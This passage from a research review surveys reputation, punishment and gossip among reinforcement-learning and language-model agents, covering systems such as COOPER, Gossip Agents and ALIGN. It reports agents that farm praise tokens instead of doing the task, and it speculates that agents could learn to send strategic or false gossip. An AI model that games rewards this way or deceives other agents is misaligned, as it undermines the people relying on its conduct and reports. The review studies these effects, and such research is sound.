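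The Classifier Norm Model's bonus gives raters a reason to punish even when they gain nothing from the target's later behaviour. The bonus was 0.2 in the berry game and 1 in the cleaning game, where a correct punishment earned the same reward as an apple. LR2's penalty for disagreement also pushes raters towards a common judgement, but it is only one part of their training signal. The bonus in the Classifier Norm Model depends only on agreement with the group, so a rater can earn it by enforcing a norm that makes the rater worse off.

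Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, earnings rose early and then fell sharply. One possible reason is that a classifier loses the ability to classify behaviour that has disappeared, which allows that behaviour to return. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with access to the full record.

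### Praise as reward and praise as information

In MATE and PED-DQN, agents treat praise as a reward to maximise. B could also treat praise as evidence of what the rater wants, which can lead it to behave very differently.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied how people use feedback to teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Across three sets of experiments, participants strongly tended to use feedback to communicate the right action, rather than as a reward for the learner to maximise. In one task, people taught a virtual dog to follow a path to a house. Their praise for correct steps could let a reward-maximising learner earn more by going back and repeating them.

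For example, suppose the house is three steps away. The teacher gives one point for each step forward and takes half a point for each step back, and γ = 0.9. A dog that walks straight to the house earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back earns

1 − 0.45 + 0.81 − … = (1 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89.

The agent does better by repeating the loop forever than by reaching the house. If the penalty for a step back is a full point, the loop is worth only about 0.53, and walking to the house is better. But a teacher who just wants to say "not that way" has no reason to calculate such a penalty.

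Similarly, when Phan and colleagues raised the value of a MATE token to 4 in Harvest, agents with neighbours earned more by exchanging tokens than by collecting apples, which were worth one point each. Agents with nobody nearby tended to harvest greedily, because no one could send them tokens.

A learner that treats praise as information has no reason to enter such a loop. Suppose B believes that A praises 90 per cent of the steps A wants and 20 per cent of those A doesn't. If B starts out undecided about whether A wants a step, one instance of praise raises its confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. Three raise it to about 99 per cent. B would learn almost nothing from further praise, so it has no reason to seek more.

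Praise works as information when B wants to do what A wants, as in teaching. In a social dilemma, B also needs an incentive. The Classifier Norm Model uses disapproval as both incentive and information, because the target loses time or points and every agent's classifier learns from the event.

### Who pays for the signal

An agent gives up no reward when it sends a MATE token, so two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma each gain two points in training. Gemp and colleagues object that methods of this kind, including PED-DQN, leave the source of the extra reward unexplained.

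Participation is attractive because sending tokens doesn't reduce the sender's reward. Suppose every positive token and answer did. Two cooperators would each lose two points and receive two, which would leave them at −1. An agent that defected and sent nothing would still get 0, so it would do better outside the protocol.

Some methods use no signals. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents to predict their own rewards and apply the same predictions to what they saw others do. The agents had a built-in concern for how others fared but exchanged no messages. In two of three games, the best of them matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. Cooperation under a peer-reward protocol therefore doesn't show that agents needed to rate one another.

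When sending a signal does lower the rater's own payoff, rewards and punishments affect the group's total differently. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models a rater that gives up ε to raise or lower another agent's payoff by δ. A reward adds δ − ε to the total, while a punishment removes δ + ε. If A gives up one point to remove three from B, the group loses four points. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, each act of help adds four points to the total, so the group breaks even if the punishment leads B to help once more than it otherwise would.

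How much more B must help before A recovers the one point it gave up to punish B depends on whom B helps. If all of B's extra help goes to A, the punishment has to raise the expected number of helpful acts by only 0.2. If B divides its help equally among 100 agents, including A, the punishment has to raise that number by 20.

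## Gossip to third parties: learning whom to trust and what to say

Gossip works through an audience, unlike the tokens in the last section. Raters have to learn which actions deserve a bad report, and the audience has to learn how to respond to one.

### Two things to agree on

Anastassacos and colleagues described this in 2021 as two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on how to treat someone with a given label, and on which actions earn that label. Both problems have several solutions, some of them bad.

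The labels in their model were 0 and 1, and stern judging gave a 1 to good agents. The obvious convention is to help agents labelled 1 and refuse the rest, but the opposite works equally well if everyone follows it. An agent that helps only the bad gets a bad label under stern judging, so everyone ends up bad and everyone receives help. But if five of ten agents follow each convention, each camp helps its own members and refuses the other camp. An agent then meets a member of its own camp in four of nine encounters, so cooperation stays at about 44 per cent.

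Plain Q-learners mostly settled on refusing everyone, which is also an equilibrium. Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies, both with the benefit of help set at five times its cost. The first was to add fixed agents that always help those rated good and refuse those rated bad. Cooperation became reliable once these agents made up a fifth of the population.

The condition from the earlier sections predicts roughly this share. A learner gains from helping if γsb > c, where s is the share of partners that act on labels, so at their discount factor of 0.99, s must exceed 0.20. In a group of ten, a learner meets a fixed agent in 22 per cent of its encounters if there are two of them, but in only 11 per cent if there is one.

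This reasoning assumes that a learner can notice that refusing help now loses it help later. That should be very difficult if the Q-tables had entries only for the partner's label, as the paper states. But the paper also encodes behaviour as a function of both agents' labels, and the success of the fixed agents suggests that the program may have used both. If so, the lack of the learner's own label does not explain why plain learners failed.

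The second remedy, introspection, adds to an agent's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself. Let w be the weight on this imagined encounter and 1 − w the weight on the real one. If the imagined copy makes the same choice as the agent, helping changes the training reward by

−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c.

Helping therefore gives the higher payoff when w exceeds c/b, or 20 per cent, regardless of anyone's label. The paper's formula and text are inconsistent about which of the two payoffs the parameter α multiplies, so α = 0.6, the value in its combined tests, could mean a weight of 40 or 60 per cent on introspection, both of which are above the threshold.

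Introspection gives agents a reason to help but not a shared way to read labels. Almost 90 per cent of the learned policies depended on labels, but agents sometimes split between the two opposite conventions, and cooperation never exceeded 75 per cent. When Anastassacos and colleagues combined introspection with a population in which only 5 per cent of agents were fixed, cooperation rose to at least 90 per cent.

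In their hardest test, the learners also had to assign the labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both participants and earned nothing for doing so. Plain learners soon refused everyone, so the judges saw little difference in behaviour. Even when half the population were fixed agents, the learners helped one another only 30 per cent of the time. Adding introspection raised cooperation to 80 per cent. In about three quarters of cases, the agents then converged on image scoring, the same kind of rule LR2's raters learned.

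More recent results are more encouraging on the first coordination problem. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 Q-learners that saw both their own label and their partner's. When labels were assigned centrally, the agents came to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but not under image scoring. Agents that acted on labels competed with defectors at first, but once there were enough of them, the rest of the population quickly began acting on labels too. This took fewer such agents under stern judging than under simple standing. Populations passed this tipping point more easily when updates were noisy, or when learning rates depended on how often an agent had tried an action in a given situation.

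### When every agent keeps its own opinion

In all these experiments, everyone sees the same label for B. When opinions are private, agents can come to disagree even if they all apply the same assessment rule.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) gives an example with three agents, A, B and C, that start out thinking well of one another. B helps A, but C misjudges the act and rates B as bad. C then refuses to help B and considers the refusal justified. A and B still think B is good, so they rate C as bad. C's one mistake has led to two more bad ratings, even though C followed the rule throughout.

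Stern judging is especially vulnerable. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient. If a donor helps the recipient, one observer rates the donor as good and the other rates it as bad. If the donor refuses, they also disagree, the other way round. Whatever the donor does, the disagreement passes to the donor, and only another mistake can remove it. If each observer errs 5 per cent of the time, two observers who start in full agreement disagree about a given agent with probability

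½(1 − 0.81ⁿ)

after n rounds of new ratings. This is 10 per cent after one round, 33 per cent after five and 44 per cent after ten. In the long run it is 50 per cent, no better than if both were tossing coins. Lower error rates only delay this.

Simple standing is more forgiving because any action towards a bad agent earns a good rating. If the donor helps, both observers rate it as good even if they disagree about the recipient, so their disagreement spreads to the donor only when it refuses to help.

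Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested what this does to the leading eight. In their main simulations, 50 agents imitated more successful peers, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander saw an encounter with probability 0.9, and anyone who learned of a donor's action misperceived it with probability 0.05. One leading-eight strategy at a time competed with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors.

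Four of the eight, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1 per cent of the time. Another was common, but its users considered everyone bad and never helped. Two others were in use 24 and 30 per cent of the time, in cycles where unconditional helpers replaced their users and defectors then replaced the helpers.

Only a rule called consistent standing did well, at 89 per cent. Like stern judging, it gives a donor exactly one way to earn a good label in each situation. When two bad agents meet, the donor earns that label by helping, whereas under stern judging it must refuse. Even under consistent standing, cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

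Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, however, compared 16 assessment rules mathematically and found that simple standing can resist all the others if b/c is neither too low nor too high, while stern judging never can. When 10 per cent of ratings were wrong, simple standing was stable at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or below, or at 20 or above. Image scoring displaces it if b/c is too low, and the rule of rating everyone good does so if b/c is too high, because users of that rule never refuse to help anyone by mistake.

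The two papers are compatible, because a rule can be stable once it is common but still fail to spread. Hilbe and colleagues point out that under simple standing, a defector earns a good label by refusing to help another defector. This happens more often when there are more defectors, so a population that has learned to refuse has trouble recovering.

### How much gossip restores agreement

Gossip moves a population from private reputation toward public reputation. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) alternates between donation games, private observation and gossip periods of length τ until reputations stop changing. When τ is zero, everyone relies on private observation, and as τ grows without limit, opinions become identical. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) derives the same critical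 duration τ* as Kawakatsu and colleagues from a more general theory.

A short calculation for stern judging shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose observers learn about B from different encounters, so that their opinions are independent before they talk. Let g be the share of opinions that are good, e the error rate, and s the share of disagreements that gossip removes before the next round. If a donor considers a recipient good, another agent considers the same recipient bad with probability (1 − g)(1 − s). Helping improves the donor's reputation with observers who agree about the recipient and harms it with those who don't. On balance it pays if

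(1 − 2e) · [1 − 2(1 − g)(1 − s)] · b > c.

This is the stability condition from the first section, with the bracket R(C) − R(D) written out. The table uses b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05.

| Disagreements removed by gossip | Good opinions | Value of the reputation earned by helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 81% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 95% | 4.5 |

Without gossip, helping earns the donor nothing. Once gossip removes about 12 per cent of disagreements, helping earns back the one point the donor gives up, so agents need far less than full agreement for helping to be worthwhile.

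Larger groups need more conversations to remove the same share of disagreements. Suppose that in each conversation about B, one random agent adopts another's opinion. In a group of N, each conversation then reduces the chance that two agents disagree by a fraction 2/[N(N − 1)]. Removing 12 per cent of disagreements takes about six conversations about B in a group of ten, but about 155 in a group of 50. The number of conversations per agent therefore rises from about 0.6 to about three for each target, and the larger group also has more targets to discuss.

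Copying opinions makes agents agree, although a mistaken opinion is as likely to spread as a correct one. Cooperation recovers because this agreement lets a donor predict which actions others will approve of.

### How COOPER learns to judge

These theories give agents an assessment rule and a way to gossip. In the COOPER method of Song and colleagues, which the section on learned ratings mentioned, agents learn both, using only their rewards from the game. Each agent keeps an opinion of every agent, from −1 to 1, and shares its opinions with its neighbours in a network. Agents meet partners at random, so A may have to deal with someone whom it knows only from gossip. Each step has three stages:

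1. A's gossip module combines A's opinions with those of its neighbours.
2. A's policy takes the updated opinions and A's view of the game, and chooses an action. The opinions include an estimate of A's own reputation.
3. A's interaction module looks at the last two encounters between A and its partner and revises A's opinion of that partner. A's neighbours will see the revised opinion in the next step.

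All three modules are neural networks, and they depend on one another. A policy can't learn to use opinions that contain no information, and the modules that form opinions get no useful training signal if the policy ignores those opinions.

Song and colleagues address this by changing the order during training. When the program adjusts the probability of an action, it gives the policy the opinion the interaction module formed after the encounter, rather than the one A had when it acted. The gradient runs from the policy back through the interaction module and then the gossip module, which trains both to produce opinions that help A choose profitable actions.

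The reordering has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The revised opinion depends partly on the action A has just taken, so during training the policy receives information about the action whose probability the program is adjusting, information it never has when it acts.

The training objective can also include a conformity term, which penalises the squared difference between an agent's opinions after gossip and the average of its neighbours' opinions. Its weight was 0.5 when a COOPER agent joined a population with an existing norm and zero when all agents learned together. The rules that emerged in self-play therefore did not come from a built-in pressure to agree. The term acts only on the gossip module, so an agent's own experience can still override the gossip it receives.

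### Joining a population that already has a norm

Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine agents that followed fixed rules. The nine raised their opinion of a partner by 0.25 when it helped, lowered it by 0.25 when it refused, and shared these changes as gossip. When the nine played tit-for-tat but refused to help anyone with a poor reputation, the COOPER agent quickly learned to help, and mutual cooperation followed.

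The next population was harder to win over because its members refused to help anyone with a reputation of 0.5 or less. Since all reputations started at zero, they would never have helped one another. The COOPER agent learned to help them until its reputation passed the threshold, and they then began to help it. Without gossip, it would have had to help each of them three times, although any two agents met only about five times per episode. With gossip, helping one agent also improved its reputation with others.

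When the COOPER agent occupied the best-connected position in the network, the other agents began to help one another too. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to the COOPER agent's ratings. After receiving help, the COOPER agent rated its helper more highly and passed the rating on, which brought the helper closer to the others' threshold.

This comes close to showing that rating others benefits the rater, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the COOPER agent's ratings from that of its help. Its own reputation would have brought it help even if it had rated everyone at random. Any benefit it got from the others' cooperation with one another was only indirect. A version in which the agent helped as before but sent no ratings would show how much its ratings contributed.

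In a mixed population, the COOPER agent learned to distinguish three types. It helped agents whose cooperation depended on reputation and gave slightly less help to two that cooperated unconditionally. It could have refused those two every time without losing their help, but other agents would have heard about the refusals.

### Ten learners and a strange norm

When all ten agents used COOPER, they also learned to cooperate from scratch, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. Cooperation reached 73 per cent in a network with a few well-connected hubs. Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation considerably. Cooperation never emerged without the interaction module, because agents that only exchange opinions cannot connect those opinions to anyone's behaviour.

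Cooperation was 73 per cent when all opinions began at zero, 56 per cent when they began at −1 and 38 per cent when they began at 1. It also fell in larger populations, to 40 per cent with 30 agents and 34 per cent with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to cross larger networks. But they compared the populations after the same number of steps, and larger populations had longer episodes, so the groups of 60 had completed only a sixth as many episodes as the groups of ten. The larger groups might have improved with more training.

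In fully connected groups, a surprising rule emerged in which agents tended to refuse partners they had recently cooperated with and help partners they had recently refused. Hubs in the sparser network behaved similarly. Agents with few connections always helped, except after mutual cooperation, when they helped only some of the time.

Song and colleagues describe a simplified version of the rule for two agents that act at the same time. A helps B if its opinion of B is above −0.3 and refuses if it is below −0.6. A lowers its opinion of B by one after helping and raises it by one after refusing. Both opinions start at zero, so both agents help and earn 0.2 each. Both opinions then fall to −1, so both agents refuse and earn nothing. The opinions return to zero, and the cycle repeats.

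They call this a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. In their supporting example, agent B refuses once when it should help and then returns to the rule. B gains nothing, because it earns 0.5 in that round and −0.3 in the next, which adds up to the same 0.2 as before.

But B can do better by always refusing, which earns it 0.5 every two rounds instead of 0.2. Under the simplified rule, A's opinion of B depends only on what A did, so A will help in every other round whatever B does.

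| B's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refuses once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The simplified rule is therefore not an equilibrium. The full system may be harder to exploit, because the networks' input includes two past encounters and gossip from others. Still, the example shows that a learned rating can mean something very different from an ordinary one. Here, a low rating of B means roughly "I have just helped B". Neighbours who hear it may refuse B because B has recently had its turn to be helped. A newcomer that took the rating as a warning about B's conduct would be mistaken, even though A had reported its opinion exactly.

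### Fixed rules and a longer reach

In COOPER, the rating rule, the use of gossip and the policy all change together, so it is hard to tell what gossip itself contributes. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) fix the rating rule and the use of gossip, so their agents learn only the policy. They vary how far opinions spread.

When agent A sees B do something that the rules define as good or bad, A moves its opinion of B towards 1 or −1. A then replaces this opinion with the average opinion of B among agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. With a radius of zero there is no gossip, and with an unlimited radius all agents end up with the same opinion of B. B's reputation is a moving average of the population's opinion of it, and B's training reward is its payoff from the game plus its reputation.

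So, as in LR2, the designers directly reward agents for being well regarded. The bonus pools the opinions of the whole population at every radius, even when agents don't talk to one another. The radius determines what agents know when they decide how to treat B, but the disapproval of distant agents lowers B's reward either way.

In the first game, 15 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random groups of five. With each partner, an agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 3 if only the partner cooperates, 1 if both defect and 0 if only the agent cooperates. Its payoff is the average over its four partners. Everyone who sees an agent cooperate gives it a good rating. Only partners that cooperated give a defector a bad rating, so two agents that both defect don't rate each other.

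Defecting always raises the payoff by 1. Reputation runs from −1 to 1, so it can change the reward by up to 2 per round. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates eventually trains on a reward of 2 + 1 = 3 per round, and one that always defects trains on 3 − 1 = 2. The effect of reputation therefore exceeds the gain from defecting by at most 1.

A single defection also loses more than it gains. If B has a perfect reputation among cooperators and defects once, it gains 1 immediately, but four partners lower their opinion of it. These opinions gradually recover as B goes back to cooperating. The lost bonus adds up to 2 over all later rounds, however quickly opinions change, because opinions that fall less also take longer to recover. Discounting reduces this loss, but at Wu and Silva's discount factor of 0.99, it still exceeds the gain of 1 unless opinions change very slowly.

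The bonus also gives agents a way out of mutual defection. When nobody cooperates, nobody judges defectors, so all reputations stay at zero. If B helps once, it loses 1 point and its reputation rises a little. B can then go back to defecting and keep its improved reputation until it meets a cooperator. If each new observation makes up a tenth of an opinion, B receives about 0.03 more bonus each round and recovers the lost point after 35 rounds of a 1,000-round episode.

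The results fit these incentives. Agents with the bonus cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, while agents without it consistently defected. The radius made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest this is because agents meet so many others that they learn little new from gossip. Another reason is probably that the bonus already pools all opinions. In this game they compared only two local radii with an unlimited one, so the results don't show what would have happened without gossip.

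### What a wider audience changed in Harvest

Wu and Silva did test a population without gossip in Harvest, the game in which apples grow back only if agents leave some of them. Ten agents could again disable one another with a beam. An observer rated an agent badly for eating one of the last two apples it could see, or for firing at someone in good standing, and rated the agent well for leaving such an apple alone. An observer that saw no apples rated every agent in view badly.

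Without reputation, agents collected up to 67 apples each early in training and about 50 once they had learned to strip the field. In all three settings with reputation, they collected more than 110 each. One of these settings had no gossip, so most of the improvement came from the reputation bonus.

The reputation bonus was large compared with the harvest. An agent received it at each of the 1,000 steps, so a perfect reputation was worth 1,000 points per episode, while the 110 apples an agent picked were worth 110. Raising its average reputation by 0.11 earned an agent as many points as all its apples. Harvest agents were therefore trained mainly to be well regarded, and they collected more apples because the rules for good conduct also protected the field.

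Gossip did affect how agents achieved these returns. When opinions travelled further, agents left apples unpicked for longer and runs differed less from one another. With an unlimited gossip radius, agents collected the most apples and aimed their beams most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but they divided the apples less evenly than with local gossip or none. Wu and Silva suggest that when everyone knows about an agent's bad reputation, others disable that agent repeatedly, and it has little chance to repair its reputation. With local gossip, agents divided the apples about as evenly as without gossip and kept most of the gain in sustainability.

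Some of these agents may not have deserved their reputations. Under the rule about empty areas, an agent that arrives after others have eaten everything gets the same bad rating as they do. Averaging can't correct this, because the observers near the empty patch all make the same judgement.

### Sharing a belief and choosing a message

In both systems, the rating that A sends is the opinion that A uses. A COOPER agent passes on the numbers that its own policy takes as input, and Wu and Silva's agents share the opinions that appear in their own observations. Neither kind of agent has a separate output for what it tells others, so A can't think well of B and report that B is bad. A's ratings can still be inaccurate, as in the empty corners of Harvest, or mean something unexpected, as in COOPER's turn-taking groups.

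Wu and Silva's agents don't learn to rate, because their rules are fixed. COOPER agents do, but only in order to act well on their own opinions. Suppose A's low opinion of B reaches C, C refuses B, and B later becomes more helpful to A. A's rewards rise, and the algorithm makes A's earlier decisions to help or refuse more likely. It changes A's opinions only in ways that affect those decisions, because the gradient does not run through C's reaction to the gossip. A's learning therefore leaves out the terms for other agents in the formula for a rater's gain, even when those terms affect A's rewards. LR2 does train raters on how their ratings change a neighbour's later behaviour.

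A could choose what to say for its effect only if it treated the message as a separate action. Its policy would then have two outputs, one for how to treat B and one for what to tell C about B, and messages that led to later rewards would become more likely. The two outputs could differ. For example, A might keep helping B because B is useful, but warn C away so that B has more time for A. A could also tell C and D different things about B.

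Such an agent could learn to report refusals because the reports make others more helpful, but it could also learn to report refusals that never happened. Wu and Silva leave strategic gossip to future work. Song and colleagues made a first attempt at studying it by letting COOPER agents manipulate the ratings they shared, and cooperation fell.

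## Language-model agents that gossip

An agent built on a large language model can choose its words separately from its actions. It has also learned from training on human writing that a word like "selfish" is a criticism, so it doesn't have to learn this by trial and error with other agents. This training therefore partly solves the coordination problems of the last few sections before the agents first meet.

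### Learning without training

Most of the agents described so far learn when rewards change their parameters. The language models in ALIGN, a system by Zhu and colleagues, keep the same parameters throughout. After each encounter, the program adds text to an agent's prompt: what happened, what others have written, and the agent's own notes on how to do better. The agent acts differently in round 20 than in round 1 only because its prompt has changed. When the run ends, it loses everything it has learned.

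Q-learners that gain nothing from reporting drift towards random reports, but language models avoid this. When a language model gains nothing by choosing one message over another, it writes whatever its earlier training and its prompt make most likely, which is usually an accurate report.

The agents get the discount factor as a number in the prompt, where they also read that the game continues indefinitely, although the program stops it after a fixed number of rounds. The experiments therefore show whether a model can work out from a description that a good reputation is worth having, not whether it could discover this from its rewards.

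Language models have their own standards for assigning blame. They can judge any action described to them, whereas Wu and Silva had to define good conduct separately for each game. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describes a way to measure these standards by asking a model about many versions of the same encounter and combining its answers into an assessment rule.

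In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined models' judgments about groups in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. For groups of three, they found 128 assessment rules that keep cooperation high even when contributing is barely worthwhile. Under all of them, players should contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player should hold back if exactly one of the others is bad. When given more information about the people involved, language models moved towards refusing to contribute as a punishment but didn't follow the whole rule, so how a model judges an action depends partly on its prompt.

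### One encounter in ALIGN

ALIGN gives agents three roles. In the donation game, the actor is the donor, the witness is the recipient, and the audience is everyone else. An encounter has four steps:

1. The actor reads the rules, its own memories and the public log of messages, and decides whether to help.
2. The witness sees the decision. It picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words.
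3. The program adds the message to the log, where every agent can read it from then on.
4. Actor and witness each write a reflection on how to earn more in future, and the program stores it in their memories.

The action module makes the decision in the first step, and the gossip module writes the message in the second. Each is a language model with its own instructions. Both sets of instructions describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. Neither tells it to cooperate, but they do contain hints. Donors read that the recipient will publish a message about them and that this may affect how others treat them later. In the main experiments, agents also read how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

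Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, classing four as chat models and four as reasoning models. The chat models were GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LLaMA 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were o4-mini, Kimi-K2-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since replaced several with stronger models.

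### Cooperation with and without gossip

In the donation game, nine agents played 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Each agent was a donor four times. In a two-way version, five agents played ten rounds, and both members of a pair decided at the same time and then wrote about each other. The table shows how often agents helped when they believed the game had no last round, averaged over five runs.

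| Model | Donation, no gossip | Donation, gossip | Two-way, no gossip | Two-way, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
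| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model in both games, usually by a lot. The size of the increase is uncertain for some models. In the donation game, the standard errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 were more than 20 percentage points, because cooperation was high in some runs and collapsed in others.

Agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning helped in all 180 decisions, including the first ones, when the log was still empty. No agent ever had a refusal to report, and none lost help because of a bad report, so their cooperation depended little on experience. They cooperated because they inferred from the rules that gossip would matter.

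Zhu and colleagues also tried two more complex games, and gossip helped most but not all models. In the first, an investor decides how much to give a responder, the program triples the amount, and the responder decides how much to return. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini both invested nothing. With gossip, DeepSeek invested 70 per cent of its resources and o4-mini invested 32 per cent. Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either case.

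The second game was a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and buyers chose between an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one and no purchase. Only the buyers wrote messages, much like online reviews. When DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning played every role, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. Buyers' average reward nearly tripled, from 1.06 to 2.93. With GPT-4o Mini, sellers supplied high-quality goods only 13 per cent of the time even when buyers wrote reviews, and agents earned about the same as they did without reviews.

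### Do reasoning models respond better to incentives?

Zhu and colleagues contrast their results with *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which linked stronger reasoning to less cooperation in public goods games. Zhu and colleagues see reasoning models as more sensitive to incentives. These models help only when cooperation can benefit them, while some chat models help regardless.

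The researchers varied the game to test this. Cooperation is not an equilibrium if agents know which round is last, or if γ is below c/b, which is 0.2 here. The table shows how often agents with gossip helped in the donation game. A model that follows the theory should refuse to help in the first two columns and can cooperate in the other two.

| Model | Known last round | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
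|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini fit the theory almost perfectly. GPT-4o Mini nearly always helps, whatever the incentives. In its notes as a donor, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning compared the point it would save now with the help it would lose later, and it refused at γ = 0.1 because the later loss counted for so little. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donor refused at γ = 0.99 and wrote that its choice had no way to bring it rewards or retaliation later, although its instructions had described one.

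The two groups overlap a good deal, though. With a known last round, two of the four chat models refused every time, as did most of the reasoning models. Kimi-K2 helped in half of its decisions at γ = 0.1, when it should have refused. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 also have "Instruct" in their names, which usually marks a version tuned to follow instructions, so they may not belong with models that reason at length before they answer.

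DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it played both with and without its reasoning mode. In the donation game at γ = 0.99, reasoning raised cooperation from 94 to 100 per cent. At γ = 0.1, it lowered cooperation from 27 per cent to zero. The gap was wider in the two-way game, where reasoning raised cooperation from 68 to 100 per cent. These results support the claim about incentives, but only for one model.

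### Which parts of ALIGN matter

Zhu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, and the table shows how each change affected cooperation in the donation game at γ = 0.99. In the two label columns, witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1. In the last column, donors could publish their own account of what they had done.

| Model | Full system | No equilibrium advice | No reflection | Labels, meaning agreed | Labels, no agreed meaning | Donors also report |
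|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 91% | 98% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 58% | 100% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 46% | 0% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
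| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% | 0% |

Without reflection, six of the eight models cooperated almost as well or better, but Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether. The advice about equilibria made little difference to most models in this game. It had a larger effect on Kimi-K2 in the two-way game, where removing it cut cooperation from 70 to 14 per cent.

The columns for labels show how much the models rely on the ordinary meaning of words. When 0 and 1 had no stated meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent. One of its donors refused, reasoning that signals nobody could interpret gave it no credible future benefit. This is the reasoning behind a babbling equilibrium, and the donor reached it without trial and error. But the recipient in the same encounter marked the refusal with a 0, as most readers would expect, so the donor was probably too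 pessimistic.

Cooperation largely recovered when the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. Zhu and colleagues still conclude that labels can't fully replace sentences, because four models cooperated less with labels than with open-ended gossip. The evidence for this is weak, because each of the four drops could easily have arisen by chance. The largest was Qwen3's, from 69 to 36 per cent, but the standard errors of those figures are 24 and 14 percentage points. The other four models cooperated as much with labels as with sentences, or slightly more.

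Theory gives good reason to expect sentences to help. If C refuses B because B refused A, a bare 0 makes C look as bad as B, while a sentence can explain that C's refusal was justified. But this matters only after somebody has refused, and the groups that cooperated almost perfectly had few refusals to explain. In ALIGN, the witness to C's refusal is also B, who has little reason to excuse it. Readers have to find A's earlier complaint about B in the log and make the connection themselves. A better test of labels against sentences would start with some defectors in the group.

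### Defectors, colluders and false reports

Zhu and colleagues did introduce defectors when they tested the full system. In one experiment, they added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less and less over successive encounters. Because no pair meets twice, each new partner could know about the greedy agent only from the log. This experiment is therefore the study's clearest evidence that agents act on what others write, as well as on the existence of gossip.

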